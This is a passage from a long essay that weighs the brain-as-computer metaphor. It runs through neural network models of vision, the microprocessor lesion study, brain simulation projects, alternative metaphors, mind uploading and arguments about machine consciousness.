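The networks in the third case recognise objects in photographs by passing each image through a series of layers. A unit multiplies each signal from a small patch of the layer below by an adjustable strength, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is high enough. Training adjusts the strengths until the network names the objects correctly.

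In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared such networks with neurons in monkeys looking at thousands of images. For each recording site, they found the weighted sum of a network's units that best matched the responses to some of the images, and used it to predict the responses to the others. One network's last layer predicted about half of the variation that was not noise in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, although nobody had trained the network to imitate neurons. A middle layer did about as well for V4, an earlier stage. Across many networks, those that recognised objects better also predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex better.

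This suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better networks, and for a few years they did. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design odd-looking images to make chosen sites in V4 fire harder than natural images did, and the images mostly worked.

The trend has since weakened. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported in 2025, after comparing more than 600 networks, that larger ones trained on more images kept getting closer to people's behaviour, but that their match to neurons levelled off. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued the same year that networks that match or surpass people at recognising objects are becoming worse models of biological vision. However, Joséphine Raugel, Jean-Rémi King and colleagues found, also in 2025, that the largest networks with the longest training best matched recordings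 of human brains, and that networks trained on ordinary photographs did better than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. The comparisons use different recordings and scores, which may explain some of the disagreement.

It is also unclear how much a network explains about the brain when it predicts neural activity well. Suppose a neuron's response is always 2A, where A is the amount of some feature in the image. One network has a unit that responds to A, and doubling that response predicts the neuron perfectly. Another has no such unit, but has one that responds to A + B and one that responds to A − B, where B is the amount of another feature. Adding their responses also gives 2A, so this network predicts the neuron equally well, though it represents the image differently. In a 2024 comparison of more than 200 networks, Colin Conwell, Talia Konkle and colleagues found that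 networks with very different designs predicted activity in the human visual cortex about equally well.

Networks can also match neurons fairly well and still make mistakes that people don't. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that when an image of a cat was given the skin texture of an elephant, networks of the time called it an elephant, while people called it a cat. Some much larger networks have since come far closer to people on this test.

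Researchers can also train networks directly on recordings of neurons. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex trained on recordings from mice watching films. The model could be adapted to a new mouse with a little extra data, and it predicted responses to kinds of images that weren't in its training, such as moving noise. Researchers can try thousands of images on the model and then test the most interesting ones on the animal.

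The object-recognition networks offer an explanation at Marr's computational level. They suggest that cells in the inferior temporal cortex respond as they do partly because responding that way works well for recognising objects. They are weaker evidence about the steps the brain uses to recognise them.

### A chip with Donkey Kong transistors

In a 2017 paper, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. This 1970s chip has about 3,500 transistors and powered early Apple and Atari machines. They used a simulation of every transistor and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

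In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed transistors from a simulated chip one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. They tested whether the chip could still run three video games. Nearly half of the transistors could be removed individually without any effect, and nearly half were necessary for all three games. The rest affected only one or two games, so some transistors were essential to Donkey Kong alone. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to the game, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

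They also plotted tuning curves, and some transistors seemed to be tuned to the brightness of the point the chip had just drawn on the screen, though those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Other standard analyses did find real features, such as the chip's clock signal. But none revealed that the chip fetches instructions, holds numbers in registers and sends them through an arithmetic unit, which is how an engineer would begin to describe it.

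The study is a serious warning about interpretation, because each method gave results that looked like the ones neuroscientists publish, and some were misleading. But a microprocessor certainly computes, so the failure of these methods to find its computations can't be evidence that brains don't compute. If anything, it means neuroscientists could miss computations that brains do perform.

It also doesn't show that the same methods fail on brains, because a chip sends nearly every task through the same few parts and stops if one important transistor fails, whereas brains have many specialised circuits and usually survive the loss of a single cell. The choice of behaviours made the test harder too. Comparing two programs that differed only in whether they added would have helped find the adder much more than comparing two games did. In the fly, researchers also recorded and stimulated cells,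 but they already had a theory of what a compass circuit should do and could look for its parts.

### Simulating a brain

The Human Brain Project, Epstein's example of the metaphor's cost, ended in September 2023 without a simulation of a human brain. It spent about €607 million, roughly half the sum Epstein mentions. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and after Markram lost control it put more effort into shared tools and data. The project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, online research services called EBRAINS, and computer models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, which doctors began testing as a guide for surgery.

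In 2015, Markram's separate Swiss project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has roughly 2.8 million times as many neurons, and biologists still lacked most of the measurements they would need to go much further.

Epstein blames the metaphor for the failure, but some of the project's strongest critics were computational neuroscientists. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 paper on dopamine, called the project's goal of large-scale simulation "radically premature".

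The project also differed in kind from the theory of dopamine. *How Computation Explains* (Richmond, 2022) contrasts using a computer to model the weather or the solar system with building a model of the brain's own processes. A weather program solves equations that describe the air, but no one thinks the air solves them. Markram's simulated neurons likewise used equations that describe how currents flow through a cell. If the simulation had worked, it would have shown that the equations were accurate, but not whether brains compute.

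According to the theory of dopamine, the brain itself calculates an error, so the theory's terms should correspond to signals in the brain. That is why it mattered that Uchida's group found a delayed inhibition that could do the subtraction. According to the theory of the compass, the brain also computes, at least if computing includes analogue processes. The patch's position represents the fly's heading, changes by a rule as the fly turns, and can be wrong in the dark.

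The vision networks can belong in either group, depending on how researchers use them. A digital twin that predicts the activity of a mouse's neurons is like a weather model, and could be accurate even if the cortex worked quite differently from the network. Saying that the cortex recognises objects through the same series of stages as a network is a claim about what the brain computes, and there is much less evidence for that claim than for the predictions.

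The newest large projects mostly aim to predict. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers at Stanford announced in November 2026 that they would train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the work, and Stanford won't disclose the amount. The separate Digital Brain Project (2026) has chosen nine teams from 58 applications and will give each up to $500,000 to collect and format human brain data.

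Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten rounds of experiments, starting with people who watch scenes, remember them and describe them. Unlike Markram, the Stanford group doesn't plan to build a brain out of simulated cells. The researchers intend to test their model on new conditions, on other groups' data and against simpler models. These precautions are sensible, and they are easier to check than anything in the Human Brain Project's original goal.

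The researchers' boldest idea is that a model forced to match both people's behaviour and several kinds of recording from outside the skull will end up more detailed than any of the recordings, and perhaps rival electrodes inside the brain. But the scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each with many thousands of neurons. A block may look the same whether two of its neurons fire 10 and 30 times a second or both fire 20 times. Signals with finer timing, and the need to explain behaviour, would rule out some of the possibilities, but nobody knows how many. The researchers could find out by checking the model against recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

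## Should the computer metaphor be kept or replaced?

People who defend the computer metaphor today usually argue that neuroscientists can explain more with words such as "compute" and "algorithm" than with any other terms, whether or not those words apply literally. Few of them think that brains work like laptops. Even David Marr, as Brette points out, thought it misleading to call the brain a computer without qualification.

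### The case for keeping it

A false idea can lead to true conclusions. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on a heat engine's efficiency. He thought of heat as a fluid that drives an engine by flowing from hot to cold, as falling water drives a mill. There is no such fluid, but Carnot was right in his main conclusion that the limit depends on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, not on whether the engine uses steam or air.

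Carnot's comparison of a heat engine to a mill wheel also misled him. A mill wheel doesn't use up water, so he assumed that an engine doesn't use up heat, when in fact it turns some of the heat into work. Physicists could find the mistake because he had made definite claims about things they could measure.

Computational theories can be definite in the same way, and they often connect behaviour, mechanism and prediction, as the theory of dopamine did for learning. In 2023 Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues tested a model of planning on people playing a version of noughts and crosses in which the winner must get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. The model looks ahead at likely sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions by features such as three in a row, and drops unpromising lines. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as a person might. It predicted players' moves, how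 long they took and where they looked, and it indicated that better players looked further ahead.

People may play the way the model does without their brains going through its steps. But no other approach has produced theories this specific about so many things, and researchers who gave up the computer metaphor would lose a good way to form theories detailed enough to be proved wrong.

In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, Halassa rejects the comparison with digital computers but thinks that single neurons, small circuits and large networks almost certainly all carry out identifiable transformations on their inputs while representing something relevant to the animal.

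The biologist Matthew Cobb, who wrote a history of ideas about the brain, calls the field's metaphors "inevitably partial". According to an extract on the Genetic Literacy Project website, he expects their limits to outweigh their benefits one day but sees no agreement that computational metaphors have reached that point.

### Epstein's challenge, turned round

Epstein challenged scientists to explain intelligent behaviour without any part of the information-processing metaphor. It is fair to ask critics of the metaphor to do the same for language and planning, where people deal with things that aren't in front of them. Some researchers have tried and succeeded on a small scale.

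If an experimenter inserts a long enough silence after the "s" in a recording of "say", people hear "stay". In 1994 Betty Tuller, Scott Kelso and colleagues lengthened the silence step by step and then shortened it again. What people heard often depended on the direction of change as well as on the silence itself. The researchers described the listener's state by a single number, *x*, which is positive for "say" and negative for "stay". It moves like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape of height

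V(*x*) = *kx* − ½*x*² + ¼*x*⁴

where *k* rises with the length of the silence. When *k* is close to 0, the landscape has two valleys. The "say" valley disappears when *k* rises above about 0.385, and the "stay" valley disappears when it falls below about −0.385.

Suppose *k* is 0 for a silence of 40 milliseconds and rises by 0.2 for every extra 10 milliseconds. As the silence grows, the ball stays in the "say" valley until about 59 milliseconds. As it shrinks, the ball stays in the "stay" valley until about 21 milliseconds. The same 40-millisecond silence therefore sounds like "say" when the silence is growing and "stay" when it is shrinking. On some runs people switched early instead of late, and the researchers explained this by letting *k* depend on how much the listener had already heard.

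In 2002, Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager extended the model to an imagined action. They handed people rods that got steadily longer or shorter and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. The answers again fitted a landscape with shifting valleys.

These explanations are good answers to the challenge. They contain no code or algorithm, and they predict order effects that a simple rule such as "say yes if the rod is longer than a metre" would miss. But the first model assumes a listener who knows the words "say" and "stay", and the second assumes a person who understands the question. Each model also covers only a choice between two answers.

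Sentences are harder to explain in terms of dynamics alone. In 1991 Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller asked people to complete phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". People usually continued with "is" but sometimes with "are". They made the opposite mistake, using "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", much less often. An explanation must account for how the effect of "key" outlasts "cabinets", and why a plural interferes more than a singular. Around the same time, Jeffrey Elman showed that a neural network could learn to match verbs to distant subjects. Its activity after each word depended on that word and on its own previous activity, so he could describe a sentence as a path through the network's possible states. This description is dynamical, but Elman also said that the states represented grammatical structure, and it is difficult to explain what the network had learned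 without saying something similar.

A critic could describe planning by saying that a player imagines a few moves and picks the best. This passes Epstein's test because "imagine" and "pick" are older than computers, but it doesn't predict how long the player will take. A critic who also specified which moves the player imagines, in what order, and when the player stops would have written a procedure.

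Brette replies in Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), a podcast interview about the new book, that a person can carry out a computation with pen and paper without having any symbols in the brain. The procedure describes what the person does, not what the neurons do. This is convincing when there is paper, because the paper holds the intermediate results. It is less convincing for someone who plays the game blindfold, because something in the player must then hold those results.

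### One simplification among several

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks both sides go wrong by asking what the brain really is. Burnston (2024) explains the argument in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, a review of Chirimuuta's 2024 book. No two neurons are exactly the same, their interactions are innumerable, and all of this keeps changing, so scientists cannot describe the brain completely and have to simplify.

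Even a complete description might not help. *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026), the notes to an interview with Chirimuuta, links to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a map as large as their empire. Later generations find the map useless and leave it to decay.

Chirimuuta argues that treating the brain as a computer means treating a few of its many processes as the ones that matter for the mind and the rest as support. This simplification lets scientists use mathematics and ignore much of the brain's chemistry. It is useful for some purposes, but people are mistaken when they take it to describe what the brain is.

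Chirimuuta's view rests partly on what happened to earlier simplifications. In the early twentieth century, many physiologists thought that the whole nervous system was built from simple reflexes like the knee jerk. Chirimuuta (2024) says that in hindsight this was not a very good theory. Critics objected at the time that reactions found in the spinal cord couldn't account for the complex actions of a whole animal. Chirimuuta describes similar objections to later theories that explained vision in terms of cells with fixed preferences, and arm movements in terms of cells that each stood for a basic movement.

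Chirimuuta also compares neuroscience to exploring an object by touch. Physiologists remove tissue from the body or hold an animal still, and the regularities they find are partly products of how they handle the brain. These regularities are reproducible, but on this view they don't reveal a structure independent of the experiment. Different simplifications should therefore give very different pictures of the brain, with no single true structure for them to converge on.

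Burnston admires Chirimuuta's book but thinks it makes each simplification too rigid. Chirimuuta takes computation to mean a fixed series of boxes and arrows, and so ignores analogue computation. Yet neuroscientists now readily describe the changing activity of whole populations of cells as computing. Ideas also survive the theories they came from, so the change looks more like revision than replacement. Burnston notes that modern theories of reinforcement learning took up the idea of the reflex, and image-recognising networks took up the idea behind the cells with fixed preferences.

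Burnston objects most sharply to an apparent inconsistency in Chirimuuta's position. Chirimuuta says outright that the real brain could not be a computer. But if scientists only ever see the brain through simplifications, that claim must also come from a simplification, and it isn't clear why anyone should prefer that one.

Chirimuuta could answer that we can find out what one map leaves out by comparing it with another. A cyclist who has both a road map and a map of hills can see what the road map is missing. Similarly, Purkinje cells that learn an interval show that a description in terms of synaptic strengths leaves something out. But the cyclist can compare the maps only if they have a good deal in common. With this answer, Chirimuuta could keep the claim that the computational picture is incomplete, but would have to give up the idea that different pictures have little bearing on each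 other.

### Words borrowed twice

In *Brains as Computers*, Brette instead objects that the comparison is circular. Engineers described their machines with words first used for people, such as "computer" and "memory", and neuroscientists later used those words to describe brains. Brette calls this a double metaphor. The words were mental terms to begin with, so they only seem to connect the mental with the physical.

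Brette thinks the computer metaphor implies a substantial claim. Computers imitate one thing educated people do, which is calculate in small steps. Describing all perception and movement in computer terms therefore suggests that a cat catching a mouse is also doing a kind of unconscious calculation. That might be true, but it needs evidence.

We can check whether the circle matters in a given case by replacing the computer words with ordinary ones and seeing what we lose. If we change "the brain retrieves the memory" to "the person remembers", we lose nothing, so the computer version explained nothing. Brette does the same with the claim that the brain computes where a sound comes from. If that only means that we can tell where sounds come from and act accordingly, we could just say that we perceive their position. But if we replaced the error rule for dopamine cells with an ordinary sentence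 about surprise, an experimenter could no longer predict how large the signal should be. Brette's argument, though strong against loose uses of the words, is weak against theories that define their terms.

Some people, including Richards and Lillicrap, consider the dispute only a matter of semantics. Gomez-Marin (2022), in *Metaphors We Live By*, a commentary on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's book of that title, replies that this is no reason to end the conversation, because people are arguing about meaning. Lakoff and Johnson held that metaphors shape how people think as well as how they talk. If so, scientists who use a metaphor can't keep it out of their reasoning. Von Neumann, for example, was sure that the brain must have a memory partly because every computer needed one. Still, Richards and Lillicrap asked researchers to say which meaning they intend, and Gomez-Marin should welcome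 that.

Gomez-Marin says all metaphors are useful within their own domain but not outside it. He wants more metaphors for the brain rather than a ban on the computer metaphor. For instance, the brain might be like a prism, which separates colours already present in the light, or like a radio, which receives a programme without creating it. The psychologist William James made a related distinction between producing thoughts and letting them through.

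The radio metaphor is hard to test because it fits almost any result. Damage to a radio distorts the programme, so the metaphor predicts that brain damage will disturb thought, but competing views predict this too. Supporters of the radio metaphor would need to say what the signal is and how to detect it. The computer metaphor became useful when people such as McCulloch and Pitts made it exact, and nobody has yet done this for the radio.

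In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) ask whom the metaphor helps and whom it harms, a question largely independent of these. They argue that it makes human minds seem simpler than they are and computers wiser than they are, and they connect this to concerns about AI systems that perpetuate racism and other kinds of discrimination. If a bank's software turns down a loan, for example, people who think of the software as an intelligent mind may take the refusal for a considered judgement, when it depends on data and goals that the bank and its suppliers chose.

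The neuroscientist Francesco Battaglia thinks such political effects in turn influence the science through funding, publication and hiring, so critics have to address the science, the philosophy and the politics together. The harm Baria and Cross describe is plausible, but it would take surveys or experiments to find out how much of it comes from the metaphor and how much from the way companies sell software. That harm is a good reason to be careful with the metaphor in public, but it isn't evidence about whether neurons compute.

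### A community of living cells

In a summary of the 2026 book, Brette proposes replacing the computer metaphor with a view of the brain as a "self-organized, developing community of living entities" rather than an assembly of machine parts. In the interview, Brette grants that comparisons with engineering have been useful, but thinks they must have limits because nobody engineered the brain.

One of those limits concerns stability. To work out 4 × 3 × 2 on paper, a person writes down 12 and then doubles it. The 12 has to stay the same until the person needs it. Engineers had to work hard to give computers this stability. They built circuits that settle into one of two states and let them affect one another only once they have settled. Neurons never settle like this, and they affect one another all the time. A living cell has to keep itself stable. Brette notes that a mouse replaces half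 the proteins in its hippocampus in about a week, yet the cells keep their shape.

Brette studies *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims in ponds. When it bumps into something, an electrical pulse much like a neuron's spike makes it swim backwards, turn and set off in a new direction. A touch on its rear makes it speed up instead. Researchers can follow the whole sequence from the channels in the cell's membrane to the change of course without having to ask what the pulse stands for. On this view, brains consist of the descendants of such cells, and thinking is their collective behaviour.

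The proposal does draw attention to things that are easy to miss when we describe the brain as a set of components. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues showed that neurons silenced in a dish for two days strengthen their synapses, as though to restore their usual level of activity, which a transistor doesn't do. But neuroscientists discovered this without giving up computational terms, and modellers can add it to a network as one more rule.

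The book's reception suggests that its criticism has been more persuasive than its alternative. Wang Xie (2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes two reviews. In the *Times Literary Supplement*, the philosopher Tim Crane wrote that Brette argues powerfully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer. In *Nature*, Gomez-Marin praised the book for challenging entrenched theories that were holding the field back, and for treating theory as more than a support for experiment. Wang objects that Brette can hardly offer a substitute, because scientists have to take the brain apart to study it, which makes it a machine again.

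That objection goes too far. Ecologists isolate parts of a forest to study it without treating the forest as a machine, and the equations for a paramecium's electrical currents are not a program. Wang is right about the gap, though. Paul Middlebrooks, who hosts the podcast and largely agrees with Brette, told him that these ideas can leave a neuroscientist feeling paralysed, and asked what everyone who still wants to study brains should do. Brette suggested starting with the single cell as an autonomous form of life. That is a research programme, but it is still far from explaining how people speak or plan.

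### Loops instead of pipelines

Other critics start from behaviour. In *Beyond the Computer Metaphor* (1999), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek argued that it is a mistake to treat behaviour as the computation of a response to a stimulus, because animals also act to change what they sense. An animal that is too hot can sweat or walk into the shade. Cisek thinks both are forms of control, the first through a loop inside the body and the second through a loop that passes through the world. He also thinks this view makes meaning less mysterious, since shade mattered to animals long before any of them used symbols.

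Cisek and John Kalaska later found evidence for a related idea, that the brain can prepare two movements before choosing between them. In a study published in 2005, monkeys saw two possible targets for a reach and learned only afterwards, from a coloured cue, which was correct. Before the cue, cells in the premotor cortex that preferred each of the two directions were active together. When the cue came, the activity for the wrong target died away. This is good evidence against a strict pipeline, in which the brain chooses the target before it prepares the movement, but much weaker evidence against computation, because a computer can also prepare two actions and cancel one.

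This approach may suit moods well. IAI's *Neuroscience needs a new paradigm* points out that depression can follow from poverty or bereavement, from brooding on a problem, or from an inherited disposition. Moods affect what people do, which in turn affects their brains and later moods, so it is hard to say what the input and the output would be.

Critics haven't settled on one replacement. In 2022, Kelty-Stephen and colleagues asked their contributors which metaphor should replace the computer. The contributors agreed that the old one was under strain and proposed a variety of new ones. Kelty-Stephen favours turbulence, in which large swirls break into smaller ones and all the scales influence one another. According to The Transmitter's *Should neuroscience shift from a computational mind to a navigating one?* (2026), Andrea Hiott would rather start from navigation. The workshop discussed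 in Brain Inspired's *BI 244 Marco Facchin* considered, among other things, how much biological detail a good explanation needs.

| Approach | What it explains best so far | What it has hardly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Learning from reward, keeping track of direction, planning in simple games | How most of its procedures relate to particular cells |
| Shifting valleys | Why the same sound or rod gets different answers | Where the possible answers come from |
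| Control loops | Choosing between actions while acting | Long plans and language |
| Living cells | How a single-celled organism behaves, and how neurons regulate themselves | Any particular human skill |

The approaches don't all compete. A circuit can settle into stable states, form part of a control loop and consist of living cells, and still compute in the broad sense that includes analogue machines. Critics who want to replace computation altogether need a case where a computational account fails and theirs succeeds. Van Rooij's rod study comes closer to that than most.

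### The December 2026 panel

On 2 December 2026 Middlebrooks brought together the psychologist Luiz Pessoa (University of Maryland), the computational neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow (Carnegie Mellon University) and the philosopher Luis Favela (Indiana University Bloomington) to discuss whether "computation" is the right word for what brains do (The Transmitter, *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, 2026).

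All three had published or discussed their views before. Pessoa's 2022 book *The Entangled Brain* argues that mental functions come from interactions among many brain regions, so scientists can't assign each function to its own region. Favela's *The Ecological Brain* (2024) uses the mathematics of complex systems to try to unite Gibson's ecological approach with neuroscience. Earlier in 2026, according to Brain Inspired, Favela and two other ecological psychologists discussed right and wrong ways for neuroscientists to borrow Gibson's ideas.

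Pitkow is the closest of the three to the computational tradition. In *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*, Middlebrooks (2025) interviewed him about how evolution's messy constraints shape the brain's algorithms. Pitkow hopes to find principles behind the mess, because "the only things that are understandable are the principles". Chirimuuta might agree that scientists look for principles for this reason, but add that it is no reason to expect the brain to have them.

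Computation remains hard to define. Middlebrooks told Brette in April that he had struggled when Favela recently asked him to define it. Brette found it odd that people wonder whether everything is a computer when it took Turing, von Neumann and others so much effort to make one.

Pitkow's vocabulary and Favela's both fit the fly's compass, which makes it a useful test of how much separates them. A patch of activity that settles on a ring is a dynamical system, and it also keeps an estimate of the fly's heading. But the two vocabularies suggest different experiments. A researcher who thinks in algorithms would probably ask whether the fly combines information from landmarks and its own turns as accurately as the noise in each allows. One who thinks in loops between animal and world might ask what happens to the patch when the fly turns and the scene doesn't move.

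## If the brain is not a computer, can a computer have a mind?

Because Epstein rejects the computer metaphor, he predicts that nobody will ever become immortal by uploading their mind to a computer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the neuroscientist Randal Koene had all predicted that people soon would. Epstein says they treat consciousness as software, and that the brain contains no software to copy.

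He also relies on the uniqueness problem, which is that the same experience, such as a concert, changes two people's brains differently. His argument also depends on the claim that a snapshot of a brain would mean nothing outside its own body. Following the neurobiologist Steven Rose, he says the snapshot might also mean nothing to anyone who didn't know the owner's whole life history.

### Copying one particular brain

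If every brain stores Beethoven's Fifth differently, scientists can't learn the format from a few volunteers and then look for it in everyone else. They have to measure each brain in detail.

But people can copy things they can't read. A photocopier can reproduce a letter in a language nobody in the office knows, and a unique letter is no harder to copy than any other. Someone who recorded every relevant detail of a brain, and knew the general rules by which neurons behave, wouldn't need to know which details came from the concert.

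The argument from life history has a similar weakness. A person's past affects what they do next only through the traces it has left in their brain, body and surroundings, so a copy of those traces should be enough to reproduce the behaviour. History could still matter to what the copy can be said to remember. A copy made last week might describe the person's wedding in detail, but we might hesitate to say that it remembers the wedding, because it wasn't there.

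Epstein is right that a brain needs a body. Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), by the neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev, describes uploading as possible in theory, with the uploaded person living in a simulated environment. The simulation would have to include a body and its senses, which adds work but isn't a new kind of obstacle.

A snapshot of the brain poses a harder problem. BrainFacts' *Heads in the Cloud* compares it to a photograph of a Ferrari, which doesn't show what happens when you press the accelerator. Long-term memories survive operations that silence the brain, so a snapshot wouldn't have to catch the brain's activity at the right moment to record them. But the brain's lasting structure includes much more than its wiring.

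The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known its complete wiring diagram for decades. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the MIT researcher Davy Deng says that scientists have still not emulated its brain activity, and concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. A diagram may show that one neuron connects to another but not whether the first excites or inhibits the second. If we didn't know this for ten connections, 1,024 (2¹⁰) different circuits would fit the same diagram. Deng wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings from the whole worm as it behaves.

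Nobody knows how much detail about a brain a computer would need to reproduce a human mind. Mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and researchers expect mapping a mouse's to take another 10 to 15. Epstein's pessimism about the near future is therefore reasonable, but the uniqueness of each brain doesn't support his claim that we will never download a human mind.

Even a perfect copy might not give a person the survival they wanted from uploading. The philosopher Huaping Wang (2026) argues that if an upload isn't conscious, there is no point in its continuing, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". This is convincing if the scan leaves the original person alive, because there are then two people, and one can die even if the other survives. It is less convincing if the change is gradual, like the body's replacement of its own molecules.

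### Four claims

Epstein moves quickly from saying that the brain isn't a computer to saying that no computer will hold a human mind. Four claims are easy to run together here:

1. The brain is a computer.
2. A computer could simulate a brain.
3. The simulation would think.
4. The simulation would be conscious.

If the brain is a digital computer, then another computer could in principle simulate it exactly, because a universal machine can run any program. If the brain is an analogue computer, the simulation would be approximate. Computers can also simulate things that aren't computers, such as the weather, so Epstein could be right that the brain isn't a computer and still be wrong about simulating it.

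Whether simulating something amounts to doing it depends on what is being simulated. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer". Similarly, a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. But a simulated calculator, such as a phone app, really adds. Rain has to consist of water, whereas adding only requires turning inputs into the right outputs.

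Simulating thought seems more like simulating addition, which produces real sums, than like simulating rain, which makes nothing wet. If a simulated brain plans a route across town for a robot and steers it there, it would be strange to say that no planning took place. Seth accepts much of this. He defines intelligence mainly by what a system does, so a good enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence.

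Consciousness is different because it concerns what it feels like to be a system, if it feels like anything. Concluding that a simulated brain would feel pain requires a further assumption, computational functionalism, which holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Someone can believe that the brain is a computer and still reject this assumption, since the brain might compute where a sound comes from while its experience of the sound depends on chemistry. One reply is that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth answers that this assumes what it is supposed to show, that a simulated person feels anything.

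Proving that brains don't compute wouldn't prove that computers can't have minds, because a computer could think or be conscious in its own way, just as Shallit's flying machine flies without feathers.

### Coping in a complicated world

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that people are entirely physical but deny that a computer could simulate a brain. Their objection, first made at length in a 2022 book, is that mathematical models can't capture complex systems such as organisms, markets and the weather. These systems keep exchanging energy and parts with their surroundings, and small differences in how they start can lead to large differences later. They are also non-ergodic, which means that an average over many cases can be a bad guide to how one case develops over time.

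Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Players who start with £100 have £105 on average after one round. But a player who wins once and loses once has £90, and anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose about 5% a round in the long run. They conclude that a machine trained on past data has no guarantee of doing well in a world that works like this gamble.

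The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sets out their case as two arguments. In both, an adequate model is one that is accurate enough for the purpose at hand, such as predicting a system or building one. The Coping Argument is:

1. Computers can't adequately model some complex systems.
2. People cope in a world full of such systems.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by adequately modelling some of these systems.
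4. So our brains are not computers.

The Emulation Argument has the same starting point:

1. Computers can't adequately model some complex systems.
2. Our brains are systems of this kind.
3. If computers can't adequately model our brains, they can't emulate them faithfully enough for whole brain emulation.
4. If computers can't emulate our brains that faithfully, our brains are not computers.
5. So our brains are not computers.

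Simon grants the starting point for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" has two meanings. It might mean controlling complex systems as well as we could if we had adequate models of them, but people don't do that. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because they can't predict the weather, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. Or it might mean getting by with rules of thumb, but then computers can cope too, without an adequate model of anything. For example, a fielder who follows Chapman's rule can catch a ball in the wind without modelling the wind.

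Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". People often handle new situations well, but millions of years of evolution and their own childhoods have prepared them to do so.

Simon replies to the Emulation Argument that "faithfully enough" also has two meanings. It can mean matching a particular case or producing a realistic case of the same kind. Nobody can predict days in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, a computer might be unable to match every choice one person makes and still have a mind of the same general kind. Musicians in the 1980s made real music with the SP-1200, a drum machine that couldn't reproduce the finest details of a human drummer's timing.

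If "faithfully enough" means matching one person exactly, then failure doesn't show that the person's brain isn't a computer. An artificial neural network is a computation, yet nobody could copy its every choice without knowing its exact connection strengths. If the phrase only means producing a mind of the same kind, Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that computers can't do it.

Simon's reply helps people who want to build minds more than people who want to upload their own, because uploading requires a copy of one particular person. But the copy may not need to be exact. The same person might choose differently after a bad night's sleep, so a copy could perhaps differ by about that much and still count as that person.

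Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because computers can simulate anything physical. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but nobody has shown that a mind depends on such fine detail.

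In an earlier article, *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) went further and said that machines will never be conscious because nobody can model consciousness mathematically. But people often make things they can't model. Parents produce conscious children without any theory of consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer, unlike an embryo, only carries out a mathematical model. That is true, but engineers don't have to work out the model in advance. They train networks to recognise faces without knowing how to write down the rules for doing so.

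### Does the material matter?

Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the signals it gets from the body, largely to keep the body alive. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad, since they reflect how well the brain is doing this. Even single cells work to stay alive by constantly rebuilding themselves, which computers don't do.

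Seth's account plausibly explains why human feelings are so closely connected with the body. It is weaker evidence that nothing without a living body could have feelings, because all the conscious things we know of are alive, and we can't tell from them which of their features are necessary for consciousness. Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

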